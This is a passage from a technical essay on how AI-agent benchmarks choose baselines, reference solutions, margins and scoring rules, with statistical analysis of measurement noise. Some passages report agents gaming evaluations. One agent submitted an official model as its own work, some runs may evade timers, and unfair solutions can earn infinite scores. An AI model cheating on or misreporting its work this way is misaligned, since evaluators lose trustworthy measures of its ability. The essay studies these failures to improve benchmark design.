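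Many of the expert patches' gains are real but too small to measure reliably. Of the 140 patches, 48 beat the baseline twelve times in a row. If a patch had no effect and each replay were a coin toss, that would happen about once in 4,096 tries. Replays on the same machine aren't fully independent, but luck can't account for 48 such patches.

The unit tests are a likely cause. They check correctness, usually on small inputs, and in SWE-Perf they take 0.28 seconds on average with the original code, so a 5% saving is 14 milliseconds. Much of the time may also be spent in code that the expert didn't change. If a function takes up 10% of a test's runtime and the expert makes it ten times as fast, the whole test still takes 90% + 1%, or 91%, of the original time, which is a 1.1-fold speedup. If the function took up 90% of the runtime, the same patch would make the test more than five times as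 fast.

He et al.'s own results support this, because the experts' gains were larger on tests with longer runtimes. GSO and SWE-fficiency use workloads designed to measure speed, which the auditors say is probably one reason those benchmarks have larger margins.

Small margins also make agents' performance hard to measure. In the original SWE-Perf results, the best agent reduced runtimes by an average of 2.26% over all tasks, including those it failed. That is less than half the minimum reduction the benchmark sets for an expert's patch on a single test. Averaging over 140 tasks reduces the noise in the overall score, but a 2% gain on any one task is hard to interpret.

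### Build and runtime settings

Build and runtime settings can also change a measured speed-up. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 32 tasks adapted from scientific software and supercomputing competitions. In each, an agent tries to speed up a complete program and may change compiler options and runtime settings as well as the code. In one experiment, Liu, Li and colleagues replayed the same source code for GROMACS, a program that simulates the motion of molecules, under different build and runtime settings. The measured speed-up ranged from 0.29 to 2.12.

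The fastest settings were about 7.3 times as fast as the slowest. A designer who timed the baseline with the slow settings and the reference with the fast ones could report a sevenfold margin between two identical programs. That margin would comfortably satisfy the GSO and SWE-Perf rules and be close to that of AutoLab's flash_attention.

GROMACS seems to be an extreme case. Liu and colleagues rescored the agents against a version of the baseline that differed only in its configuration, and scores fell by between 0.5 and 2.4 points out of 100. Agents had tuned the compiler or build in only 40 of 476 runs analyzed from an earlier version of the benchmark. Most of the measured gains must therefore have come from the code. But a designer sets the margin for each task separately, and a small average effect over 32 tasks doesn't ensure that the margin is large enough for a task like GROMACS.

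The same paper gives an estimate of ordinary measurement error. The team ran the verifier once on the unmodified program for each of the 32 tasks. An unmodified program should score exactly 1. The median was 0.999, but scores ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, so measurement error made one program appear about 8% slower than it was. An error of that size is larger than the smallest gain SWE-Perf accepts, but small compared with a twofold margin.

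Optimisations also affect each other. In a program built on QiboTN, which simulates quantum circuits, one code change made the program 1.01 times as fast on its own and 6.4 times as fast once another change was in place. The margin for such a task depends on which changes the baseline already contains. If it contains neither, an agent can find the first change, which is half of the expert's solution, and see almost no improvement. The task may still be a good test of persistence, but the designer should know about this interaction before deciding that the task is too hard.

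### A fixed ratio or a noise-based rule

A large fixed ratio is useful mainly because ordinary measurement error can't produce one. It also tolerates a change of machine, which matters for AutoLab because Xu and colleagues calibrated the anchors for their own hardware. If someone reran the tasks on a computer 1.5 times as fast and kept the published anchors, the unchanged sstable_compaction_rs program would finish in 66 milliseconds instead of 99. It would seem to have covered more than half the distance to the reference's 41 milliseconds. The unchanged fft_rust program would still take 6.7 seconds, against a reference of 1 millisecond.

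A tenfold rule excludes most real optimisation work. Deng and colleagues report median expert speed-ups far below tenfold for GSO and the SWE-fficiency sample, so more than half the tasks in each would fail the rule. Yet the maintainers of widely used software thought these changes worth merging. Competent code can rarely be made ten times faster, so a designer who insists on that margin will tend to end up with naive baselines. The resulting tasks may mostly test whether an agent knows the right algorithm.

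A noise-based rule allows realistic gains to qualify and adjusts to each task, requiring a larger saving when a program's timings vary more. Its weakness is that the designer usually measures the noise on one machine. Twenty repetitions show how much the timings vary on that machine, but even more repetitions wouldn't show what happens on a processor with a different cache or faster memory.

Shetty and colleagues found that the speed-ups from agents' patches differed considerably between machines with 16, 32 and 64 cores. They therefore compare the agent's version with the expert's on the same machine, which removes much of the machine's effect on the result. This doesn't help when the expert's patch no longer produces a speed-up, because an agent could then match the expert by changing nothing.

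The size of the gains and the quality of the workloads seem to matter more than the choice of statistical test. The rules applied to different tasks, so the audit doesn't show which rule is best. SWE-fficiency, which uses a noise-based rule, did best, but its expert patches typically cut the runtime by more than half, and gains of that size would pass almost any rule. SWE-Perf also uses a noise-based rule, with an added minimum, and it did worst.

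The right margin also depends on what the designer wants to measure. A very small margin is enough to show that the reference is faster. On the AutoLab systems task with the narrowest margin, the baseline takes 99 milliseconds and the reference takes 41, a gap of 58 milliseconds. If the timings varied by 3%, the noise would be about 3 milliseconds, and the gap would be nearly 20 times the noise.

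Grading partial progress requires a much wider margin. If the smallest improvement a benchmark can reliably detect is 5%, a 1.2-fold margin has room for fewer than four successive improvements of that size, a 2.4-fold margin for 18, and a tenfold margin for 47. GSO mainly tests whether an agent has matched the expert, so a narrow margin is enough. AutoLab gives credit for each improvement along the way, which justifies its tenfold target better than noise does.

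A designer can also combine the two kinds of rule. A sensible combination would require a speed-up of at least 1.2 on every test and a gap several times the size of the noise, with the same settings for both programs. The designer would then repeat the measurement on a second type of processor. The extra machine time costs little compared with paying an expert to write the reference.

When a task narrowly misses the margin, the designer can first try a workload that spends more of its time in the code the expert improved, provided that real users run such workloads. Some valuable gains will still be small, such as a 5% saving in a program that runs on thousands of servers. A benchmark can include such a task if the designer fixes the machine type, times the baseline again alongside every submission, and states that the margin holds only on that machine type.

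## Setting the margin for model-development tasks

A tenfold margin is impossible for most model-development tasks. In AutoLab's data_select_ifeval, the agent chooses training examples for a small language model, and the baseline model follows all the instructions in 38% of the test prompts. Ten times that would be 380%. In scaling_law, the baseline perplexity is 25, so a tenfold improvement would require a perplexity of 2.5, but the expert reached 18.

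Ratios also depend on how the designer expresses the metric. Going from 98% to 99% correct raises accuracy by about 1% but halves the error rate. Lowering perplexity from 25 to 18 is a 28% reduction, but it reduces the average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, by only 10%. The video task, moving_mnist_world_model, measures image quality in decibels, which are already logarithmic. Its margin of 6 decibels corresponds to cutting the squared error to about a quarter.

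Xu and colleagues instead ask for "a clear statistical gain" on these tasks, without giving a number. The natural reading is that the margin must be large compared with how much the result would change if the designer measured it again. Their seven tasks have these anchors:

| Task | Metric | Baseline | Reference | Margin | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| data_select_ifeval | Share of prompts with every instruction obeyed | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.10 | None |
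| grpo_multisource | Accuracy on visual maths problems | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.45 | Keep at least 90% of general image accuracy |
| multilingual_ocr | Character error rate (lower is better) | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.40 | None |
| scaling_law | Perplexity (lower is better) | 25 | 18 | 7 | None |
| moving_mnist_world_model | Quality of predicted video frames, in decibels | 14 | 20 | 6 | None |
| flux2_klein_lora | Combined image-quality score | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.39 | Beat the untuned model |
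| llm_online_serving | Throughput and response time, weighted equally | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Pass a correctness test |

The last task is closer to a systems task. The agent speeds up the program that serves a finished model to users, and the model stays fixed, so the noise is mostly timing noise. The other six tasks involve training a model, which adds a different kind of noise.

### Training randomness and finite test sets

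Training uses random numbers to order the examples and to set the starting values of new weights. In grpo_multisource, the model also learns from answers it samples at random. Two runs of the same recipe therefore produce slightly different models.

The other source of noise is the test, which is only a sample of the questions the designer cares about. A model can by chance score higher on that sample than it would on the full set. If the model's true success rate is p and the test has N questions, the standard error of the measured rate (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(p(1−p)/N). When p is 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 on a test of 100 questions and 0.016 on a test of 1,000.

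Training the same recipe more than once produces models that differ by chance in actual quality, not just in test score. An agent that submits a finished model can therefore train the same recipe five times and submit the best one. If the results follow a bell curve and the agent can tell which model is best, its submission will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations better than a single run, without any new idea. A reference trained only once doesn't have this advantage.

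The remedies also differ. Training the reference several times and averaging the results reduces the first kind of noise. It does little for the second, because every run is scored on the same questions, so reducing that noise requires a longer test.

### How wide the margin has to be

Let D be the margin and σ the standard deviation of scores from one run to the next. The designer trains the baseline n times and the reference n times, then averages each set of scores. Each average has a standard error of σ/√n. The errors of the two averages are independent, so their variances add, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

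The reference reliably beats the baseline if D is several times this standard error. If the requirement is three standard errors, D must be at least 4.2σ with one run of each, 2.4σ with three runs of each and 1.3σ with ten.

The designer's extra runs don't reduce the noise in an agent's score. If a benchmark divides an agent's improvement over the baseline by the margin D, each score has noise of σ/D. A margin of 2.4σ was enough to show that the reference is better, but it gives a single score a standard deviation of about 0.4 on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the reference is 1. An agent that rediscovered the expert's exact recipe could easily score 0.6.

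Suppose the designer wants to detect a difference of 0.1 between two agents at two standard errors, with three runs each. Then 2 × √(2/3) × σ/D can't exceed 0.1, so D must be at least about 16σ. That is more than six times the margin needed to show that the reference is better than the baseline.

Few designers will manage 16σ on every task, and they may not need to. Agents' scores vary a good deal from run to run even when the measurement is precise, because agents try different things. In their main comparison of eleven models, Xu and colleagues report average standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.19 across three runs of the same task, including some measurement noise. If an agent's own variation is 0.15, measurement noise of 0.05 raises the total only to 0.16, but noise of 0.20 raises it to 0.25. A σ/D of about 0.05 to 0.1 is therefore a sensible target, and going much lower brings little benefit.

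### A narrow and a wide margin in AutoLab

The margins of data_select_ifeval and grpo_multisource differ by a factor of 4.5. data_select_ifeval uses IFEval, a public test of whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. IFEval has 541 prompts, and the calculation below assumes that the verifier uses them all. grpo_multisource, the visual maths task, uses 100 held-out problems from MathVista. The table includes only the noise that comes from having a finite number of test items, calculated at a success rate halfway between the anchors.

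| | data_select_ifeval | grpo_multisource |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 541 | 100 |
| Margin (D) | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Noise from the test alone (σ) | 0.021 | 0.049 |
| D in standard errors, with one run of each solution | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| σ/D | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The visual maths test is more than twice as noisy, but its wider margin more than makes up for that. Both references beat their baselines by more than three standard errors. However, data_select_ifeval is much worse for telling agents apart, because test noise (σ) is a fifth of the distance between the anchors (D), even before counting randomness from training. Reducing σ/D to 0.1 would require about 2,450 prompts, more than four times as many as IFEval has, compared with about 120 problems in grpo_multisource.

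In the published results, two groups of models have scores too close to rank the models within each group. On data_select_ifeval, five of the eleven models averaged between 0.43 and 0.49, which corresponds to an accuracy difference of 0.006, or about three prompts out of 541. On grpo_multisource, seven models averaged between 0.79 and 0.85, which is also a difference of about three questions.

This noise also affects the agents. In grpo_multisource, the local test script uses only 20 maths problems, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 0.11, about a quarter of the margin. An agent that keeps whichever version scored higher on this test will often keep the worse one.

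This may help to explain a result from Li and colleagues, who scored how well agents keep their best solution and recover after a change makes things worse. Agents averaged 0.743 on model-development tasks, the lowest of AutoLab's four categories, although they were best at producing changes that ran correctly in that category. Noisy feedback would lower the score, but so would poor judgement, and the study doesn't separate the two.

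### Comparing answers to the same questions

A designer can reduce test noise without adding questions by comparing the two models' answers question by question. The formula for the standard error of a difference treats the results as if each model had taken its own random test. But both models answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the noise cancels out in a paired comparison.

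On 541 prompts, the data_select_ifeval baseline would get about 206 right and the reference about 260, a difference of 54. If we treat the two results as independent, the difference in accuracy is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.030. Suppose instead that we compare them prompt by prompt, and that the reference alone gets 76 right, the baseline alone gets 22 right, and the two agree on the other 443. Only the 98 disagreements contribute to the noise, so the standard error falls to √(98 − 54²/541) / 541, or 0.018, and the margin rises from 3.3 standard errors to 5.6.

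Pairing the answers helps more when the models disagree on fewer prompts. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 268 prompts, and pairing wouldn't help at all. Pairing also doesn't reduce the randomness from training, so the designer still has to train each recipe more than once. But it takes almost no extra work, because the verifier only has to save the result for each prompt as well as the average.

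### Buying one skill with another

Narrow training can improve the tested skill while damaging others. For example, a model trained only on geometry problems may get worse at describing photographs. Without a check on those other skills, an agent can earn a high score with a model that is impractical to use, and part of the reference solution's margin over the baseline may also come at the expense of those skills.

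The retention gate in grpo_multisource guards against this. It is crude, since a model that loses 9% of its general accuracy keeps its full score while one that loses 11% scores zero. It also adds noise. Suppose the general test has 100 questions and the model needs 63 correct answers to pass. A trained model whose true accuracy is still 70% would fail by chance about 5% of the time. A longer general test would make such failures rarer, and a designer could also reduce the score gradually as the loss grows.

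AutoLab has no such gate for data_select_ifeval, although the task needs one about as much. The agent picks up to 5,000 examples from a pool of 50,000, which comes from 19 sources that include maths, code, other languages and safety. The agent could pick only instruction-following data, and any loss of skill in the other areas wouldn't affect its score. The cap on examples and the use of LoRA probably limit the damage, but the verifier doesn't measure it.

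The other gates in the table deal with simpler problems. A serving program could become faster by returning wrong answers, so the llm_online_serving task has a correctness test. A language model trained from scratch, as in scaling_law, has no earlier skills to lose, so that task doesn't need a retention gate.

### Official models as the reference in PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses existing models as references, which avoids the work of writing them. Its agents do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent gets a raw model, one target test, internet access and ten hours on a single GPU, but no starting code. Pairing four small models with seven tests gives 28 tasks.

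The baseline is the raw model, and the reference is the official assistant that the model's developer made from it. The table gives average scores over the four models, in percent. The last column comes from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes a team of cooperating agents built on GLM-5.2 and has some of the latest results.

| Test | Raw model | Raw model shown examples | Official model | Weight in the average | TrainExplorer |
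|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 29.2 | 0.23 | 11.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 70.2 | 0.09 | 34.7 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 85.0 | 0.07 | 92.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 36.2 | 0.22 | 31.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 87.0 | 0.09 | 78.5 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 43.3 | 0.18 | 30.9 |
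| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 71.5 | 0.11 | 59.0 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 51.1 | | 39.0 |

These margins are very wide, from 27 to 84 points, partly because the baseline is weak. GPQA is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing should score 25%. The raw models score 8.5% because they often don't answer in the required format. A model that had learned only to guess in the right format would close 60% of the gap to the official model's score.

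Rank and colleagues say they expect agents to get from 7.5 to about 30 fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. They kept the prompts fixed to measure what training adds, and they report separately that the raw models score 18.1 when the prompt includes a few worked examples. When they published in March 2026, only five of the agents they tested beat 18.1. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2. That is 36% of the way from the raw models' 7.5 to the official models' score, but only about 15% of the way if the scale starts at 18.1.

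Each test's weight in the table is proportional to 1 divided by its margin, so a test with a smaller gap between the raw and official models gets more weight. Closing half the gap on one test is therefore worth as much as closing half the gap on any other.

However, dividing by a small margin also magnifies noise. AIME 2025 has the largest weight but only 30 problems, so its average across the four models rests on 120 answers per run. One extra correct answer raises the AIME average by 0.83 points and the overall score by 0.19. An extra correct answer on a test with hundreds of questions changes the overall score far less.

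Scores have risen quickly. A later version of *PostTrainBench* reports a score of 27.9 for the best agent. In *TrainExplorer*'s comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 36.2 and TrainExplorer scores 39.0. These scores close 66% and 72% of the gap between the raw models and the official ones.

It is less clear that TrainExplorer is better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Rank and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times and found a standard deviation of 1.8 points in its overall score. If the two newer systems vary as much, the 2.8-point difference between them is about 1.9 standard errors with three runs each, and only 1.1 with one run each. The gap between the raw models' scores and the official models' scores is about 24 times that standard deviation, so the benchmark has plenty of room to separate systems that differ by more than a few points.

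The official models are also hard to compare fairly with the agents' models. Their developers used thousands of GPU-hours, compared with the agents' ten, but were building general assistants, while an agent trains for a single test. PostTrainBench has no retention gate, so an agent's model can lose other abilities without penalty. In one run, an agent trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. That higher score doesn't show that the agent made a better general assistant.

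Another of the reported wins is probably within the noise. An agent's version of Gemma scored 33% on GPQA and the official version scored 31%, which Rank and colleagues call a substantial gain. GPQA's main set has 448 questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 3 points if we treat the results as independent. Comparing the models question by question would reduce this error, but a 2-point gain would be convincing only if the models agreed on almost every question.

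An agent can also download a public reference, a risk that a hidden one avoids. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of one model as its own work. Rank and colleagues use a language model to check each run for such cheating and assign the raw model's score to any run that fails the check.

### Published records in AIRS-Bench

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks, each drawn from a machine-learning paper. The reference for each task is the best published result, or state of the art. Agents get no baseline code. They start with training data, test inputs and 24 hours on a GPU, according to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026).

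Because there is no starting solution to measure, the bottom of the scale is the worst result that any agent obtained. The weakness of this method is that the worst result can only fall as people test more agents. A single agent that submits nonsense can widen the margin and raise every other agent's score.

The scale uses the logarithm of the distance to a perfect result. In a task on finding relevant computer code, the published record is 0.6113, which is 0.3887 short of perfect. *AIRA_2* (2026), which tests a later research agent, reports a best result of 0.5772, which is 0.4228 short, and a normalised score of 91.1 out of 100. These figures are consistent with a scale whose worst result is zero, since log(0.4228) / log(0.3887) is 0.911. An agent that reaches a perfect result gets an infinite score. *AIRA_2* reports one such case, on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and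 warns that infinite scores usually come from unfair solutions.

Lupidi and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents beat the published record on four tasks and missed it on sixteen. The later AIRA_2 agent beat the code generation record in all three of its runs, averaging 0.231 against 0.187. It also averaged 0.995 against a record of 0.962 on the pronoun test, but that margin is much less convincing. The agents' scores are consistent with a test of 104 questions, on which even a perfect result would beat the record by only about four questions.

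A published record is usually a single number, the best of many attempts by many teams, and lucky attempts are more likely to become records. A designer who reran the record-setting method several times would probably get a slightly lower average. An agent that falls just short of the record may therefore have found an equally good method.

*NatureBench* (2026) has 90 tasks in which coding agents try to match results from papers in the Nature family of journals. An agent matches the published result if it does at least as well, but surpasses it only if it leads by more than 0.1 on a normalised scale. Each of the twelve agents rarely surpasses the published result. Because the threshold isn't adjusted for each task's noise, it may be too strict for some tasks and too lenient for others.

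### Record rules in training contests

Public training contests have had to set their rules according to the noise between runs, because contestants submit many small improvements and each new record becomes the baseline for the next. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. So that one lucky run can't set a record, contestants must repeat the run enough times to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average run reaches the target.

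OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes, also requires a new record to reduce the loss by at least 0.005, with the gain again shown at the 1% significance level. Suppose a contestant's runs beat the old record by 0.007 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If the old record is treated as a fixed number, the contestant would need nine runs to show with a standard t-test that the true gain is above 0.005. With an average gain of 0.010 and the same standard deviation, four runs would be enough.

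In the same unit, the scaling_law margin is 0.33, more than 60 times the minimum gain in Parameter Golf. A contest can accept such small gains because contestants repeat their runs, whereas AutoLab usually has only three attempts per model.

Benchmarks set quality targets and allowed for random variation before these contests did. MLPerf, which began in 2018, measures how long computer systems take to train a model to a set quality, and averages several runs because the time varies with the random numbers used in training. AlgoPerf later used the same approach to compare training algorithms, basing its targets on what well-tuned standard methods could reach.

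The designer of an agent task can apply the significance test to the two anchors. Three to five training runs of each solution are usually feasible, since these tasks take hours on one GPU rather than weeks on thousands. If the margin is too small, the easiest fix is usually a longer test.

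## Turning baseline and reference into a score

A task with a baseline and a reference also needs a rule that turns any result into a score. AutoLab has two such rules, one linear and one logarithmic. Both give 0 to a result no better than the baseline, but matching the expert reference earns 1 on the linear scale and 0.5 on the logarithmic one.

### The linear score

For 15 of the 36 tasks, including all seven model-development tasks, Xu and colleagues use a linear score. On 13 of them, it measures how far a result has moved from the baseline to the reference:

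s = (B − m) / (B − R)

The score is s = (B − m)/(B − R), where m is the agent's result, B is the baseline's result and R is the reference's. In scaling_law, B is 25 and R is 18, so a perplexity of 20 scores 5/7, or 0.71. The same formula works when higher is better, because both differences change sign. In data_select_ifeval, B is 0.38 and R is 0.48, so an accuracy of 0.45 scores 0.70.

This formula works well for measures that stay within a fairly narrow range, but badly for runtimes. On flash_attention, cutting the time from 750 milliseconds to 375 would score 0.58, while cutting it from 200 to 100 would score only 0.15, although both changes double the speed and the second is probably harder. On fft_rust, a program ten times as fast as the baseline would score 0.90 while still taking a thousand times as long as the reference.

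### The logarithmic score

The 19 systems and CUDA tasks and two of the puzzles therefore use logarithms:

s = ½ × log(B / m) / log(B / R)

For a runtime, B / m is the agent's speed-up over the baseline, and B / R is the reference's speed-up, which is the task's margin. Taking logarithms makes every doubling of speed on a given task add the same amount to the score. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because it cancels in the division.

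An unchanged program has a speed-up of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so it scores 0. A program as fast as the reference scores 0.5, because the two logarithms are equal. To score 1, the agent's program needs a logarithm twice the reference's, so its speed-up has to be the square of the reference's.

On flash_attention, the reference is 7.5 times as fast as the baseline, and the best agent run was 42.4 times as fast. The natural logarithms of these speed-ups are 2.01 and 3.75, so the score is ½ × 3.75 / 2.01, or 0.93. The published score is 0.94. The 42.4 comes from the agent's own timing, and a verifier measurement of about 17 milliseconds would explain the difference. Full marks would require a speed-up of 7.5 squared, or about 56, which means a runtime of 13.3 milliseconds.

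### How the margin sets the value of an improvement

The formula divides by the logarithm of the margin, so the same improvement raises the score less on a task with a wide margin. The table shows how much an agent's score rises if it runs twice as fast as the reference, and how fast it would have to run for full marks.

| Task | Margin | Gain from doubling the reference's speed | Runtime for full marks | Best score by any model |
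|---|---|---|---|---|
| sstable_compaction_rs | 2.4 | 0.39 | 17 milliseconds | 0.84 |
| regex_engine | 4.1 | 0.25 | 91 milliseconds | 1.00 |
| flash_attention | 7.5 | 0.17 | 13 milliseconds | 0.94 |
| hash_join | 500 | 0.06 | 80 microseconds | 1.00 |
| fft_rust | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.1 microseconds | 0.60 |

The effect on published scores is large. The best run on fft_rust scored 0.60 with a program about six times as fast as the expert's, while the best run on sstable_compaction_rs scored 0.84 with a program only about 1.8 times as fast.

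Some of this difference is reasonable. If an expert could make a program only 2.4 times as fast, a further doubling may be a remarkable result. But a wide margin between baseline and reference can also come from a very slow baseline, and then the formula undervalues good engineering.

### Does a score of 1 mean the best possible program?

Xu and colleagues write that scores approach 1.0 as performance nears the "practical optimum". The formula doesn't ensure this, because the runtime for full marks is R² / B, which depends only on the two anchors. Suppose the designer of flash_attention had started from a baseline twice as slow, at 1,500 milliseconds. The best possible program would be the same, but full marks would require 6.7 milliseconds instead of 13.3, and the 42.4-fold run would score 0.82 instead of 0.93.

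A score of 1 matches the practical optimum only if the optimum's speed-up over the reference equals the reference's speed-up over the baseline. On fft_rust, the optimum can't be that fast. A score of 1 would require a speed-up of 100 million, which means transforming 32,768 values in a tenth of a microsecond. A processor running at five billion cycles per second has 500 cycles in that time, so it would have to read and transform about 65 values per cycle.

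On regex_engine, the 91-millisecond target for full marks may be too easy. All three runs by Claude Opus 4.6 met it, and the best possible program could be much faster.

The full marks on hash_join are harder to believe. They require the program to match 5 million rows against 20,000 others in about 80 microseconds on a single thread, or about 12 rows per cycle at five billion cycles per second. Claude Opus 4.6 earned full marks in one run, while its other two runs averaged about 0.72. The program from that run may skip most of the rows or evade the timer, so a reviewer should read its code before treating the score as evidence of a near-perfect join.

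A score of 1 on the logarithmic scale is therefore best understood as beating the reference by the same margin by which the reference beat the baseline. A designer who wants the top of the scale to represent the optimum has to estimate it separately, for instance from the chip's peak speed.

### What the human expert would score

AutoLab's overall averages are easy to misread because matching the reference scores 0.5 on some tasks and 1 on others. The table compares Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the main comparison, with a hypothetical agent that exactly matched the listed reference on every task.

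| Category | Matching every reference | Claude Opus 4.6, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| System optimisation | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| CUDA | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Puzzle and challenge | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Model development | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| All 36 tasks | 0.70 | 0.68 |

An overall score of 0.68 is almost the same as the experts' own solutions would earn, so it does not mean the model is two-thirds of the way to expert level. The model's scores on system optimisation (0.67) and model development (0.63) are close, but the first is well above the reference level for its category and the second is well below.

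The mixture also means that AutoLab gives extra credit for beating an expert at making code faster, but not for beating one at training a model. A designer could avoid this by giving the reference the same score on every task, or by reporting the categories separately with the expert's score beside each.

### Clipping and minimum-improvement gates

AutoLab clips both scores, so anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. Clipping at the top limits how much one extraordinary result can raise an average, but it also hides differences between strong agents. In stack_machine_golf, the agent writes a program for a very simple imaginary computer using as few instructions as possible. The reference needs 3,530 instructions. Six of the eleven models scored 1.00 in their best run, though some of them may have needed far fewer instructions than others.

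Clipping does less harm when the reference is already the best possible solution. Xu and colleagues describe the 60-comparator network in discover_sorting as the known optimum. If they are right, no solution can score above the reference, so there are no higher scores to clip.

Because scores are clipped at 0, a submission that makes the program slower scores the same as one that changes nothing. Clipping also means that, with timing noise, an agent that did nothing would average slightly above 0 over many runs. On sstable_compaction_rs, an unchanged program scores 0 if it happens to run a little slower than the recorded baseline, but about 0.02 if it happens to run 3% faster.

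A minimum-improvement gate can prevent this by withholding any score until the improvement reaches a certain size. For the systems and CUDA tasks, AutoLab's gate only requires a submission to beat the baseline. This doesn't change any scores, because the clipped formula already gives 0 to submissions that don't beat the baseline.

Two puzzles have stricter gates. In adaptive_compression, the agent writes a program that predicts the next byte of a sequence, and better predictions reduce the number of bits needed to store it. The baseline uses 5.0 bits per byte and the reference uses 3.8. The gate is 5%, so a submission must reach about 4.75 bits per byte, where its score jumps from 0 to 0.09. In adversarial_splay, where the agent tries to make a self-adjusting search tree do as much work as possible, the gate is 1% and the jump is less than 0.02.

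A sensible gate is slightly larger than the measurement noise. The adversarial_splay verifier counts steps in a fixed procedure, so the same submission always gets the same result and even a 1% gate is larger than necessary. A timed task could use a gate closer to the 5% that GPUPhysBench requires.

### Two puzzles that use zero as the top of the scale

In smallest_game_player and safety_router, the agent tries to build a working neural network with as few parameters as possible. The smallest_game_player network chooses moves in a small version of Connect Four, and the safety_router network decides which requests an assistant should refuse. AutoLab lists a strong solution for each, but doesn't use it as an anchor. Instead, it sets R to zero parameters, so the score is the share of the baseline's parameters that the agent has removed:

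s = (B − m) / B

| Task | Baseline | Listed solution | Score of the listed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| smallest_game_player | 17,924 parameters | 913 parameters | 0.95 |
| safety_router | 16,641 parameters | 2,081 parameters | 0.87 |

No trained network can have zero parameters, so no model can get a perfect score. The advantage is that the scale continues beyond the listed solution, which nine of the eleven models beat in their best run on safety_router. The usual linear score would have given all nine a 1. With zero as the anchor, MiniMax M2.7's best network scored 0.92 with about 1,300 parameters, while six other models scored 0.99 with about 250 or fewer.

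Even so, strong solutions get similar scores on this scale. Halving a network from 200 parameters to 100 adds only 0.006, and a logarithmic score would reward that reduction much more.

The gates on safety_router matter more than these small differences, and in practice they make the task work much like a pass/fail test. A network scores zero if it isn't accurate enough, or if it misclassifies too many unsafe requests or too many safe ones. Most models' averages are close to 0.99, 0.66 or 0.32, which is what we'd expect if three, two or one of their runs had produced a very small working network and any others had scored zero.

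### GSO's pass mark

In GSO, Shetty and colleagues pass a patch if it is correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed-up. If the expert's version takes 100 milliseconds, the agent's can take at most about 105. The 5% allowance covers timing noise. Without it, an exact copy of the expert's patch would fail about half the time.

This comparison doesn't use the baseline, but a task still needs an expert patch that is clearly faster than the baseline. If the patch were only 1.05 times as fast, an unchanged program would reach 95.2% of the expert's speed and pass. At GSO's usual minimum of 1.2 times, the unchanged program would reach 83% and fail.

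A GSO task usually has several tests, and a patch can speed up some while slowing others. Suppose a patch runs one test at a tenth of the expert's speed and another at 1,000 times the expert's speed. The arithmetic mean of the two ratios is about 500, and the geometric mean is 10. Either would make the patch look like a huge success. Shetty and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which is the number of ratios divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Here it is 2 / (10 + 0.001), or about 0.2, so the patch fails.

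They also considered a geometric mean with a penalty for uneven results, but the penalty applies to large gains as well as large losses. With a penalty setting of 1, a patch that matched the expert on one test and was 1,000 times as fast as the expert on the other would score 0.08, while a patch that matched the expert on both would score 1.

A pass rate is easy to understand and counts every task equally, but it discards most information about partial progress. When Shetty and colleagues published GSO in May 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.0 produced correct patches for 70% of the tasks but passed fewer than 5%. By April 2026, the submission using Claude Opus 4.6 passed 41%, so the benchmark now separated strong agents from weak ones much better.

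### SWE-fficiency's ratio to the expert

*SWE-fficiency* gives partial credit by dividing the agent's speed-up by the expert's. If the expert makes a program five times as fast and the agent makes it 1.2 times as fast, the score is 1.2 / 5, or 0.24. An agent that beats the expert scores above 1, with no upper limit. The paper argues that a pass rate barely separates systems when nearly all of them fail or nearly all pass, whereas this ratio can keep rising after agents overtake the experts.

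The baseline cancels out of the division, leaving the expert's runtime divided by the agent's. An agent that changes nothing therefore scores 1 divided by the expert's speed-up, rather than 0, and SWE-fficiency gives the same score to a patch that fails its tests. This score is 0.28 at the median expert speed-up of 3.57 that Deng and colleagues report for the 100-task sample, and 0.83 on a task where the expert's speed-up was only 1.2.

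The next table applies all three rules to the same results on two AutoLab tasks.

| Agent's result | AutoLab score, flash_attention | AutoLab score, sstable_compaction_rs | GSO's rule | SWE-fficiency's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged program | 0 | 0 | Fail | 0.13 and 0.41 |
| 90% of the expert's speed-up | 0.47 | 0.44 | Fail | 0.90 |
| Same speed as the expert | 0.50 | 0.50 | Pass | 1.00 |
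| Twice the expert's speed | 0.67 | 0.89 | Pass | 2.00 |

SWE-fficiency's ratio has a clear meaning for a single task, and the margin doesn't affect what an improvement above the baseline is worth. The difficulty comes from averaging the ratios over 498 tasks.

### How one failure can dominate an average

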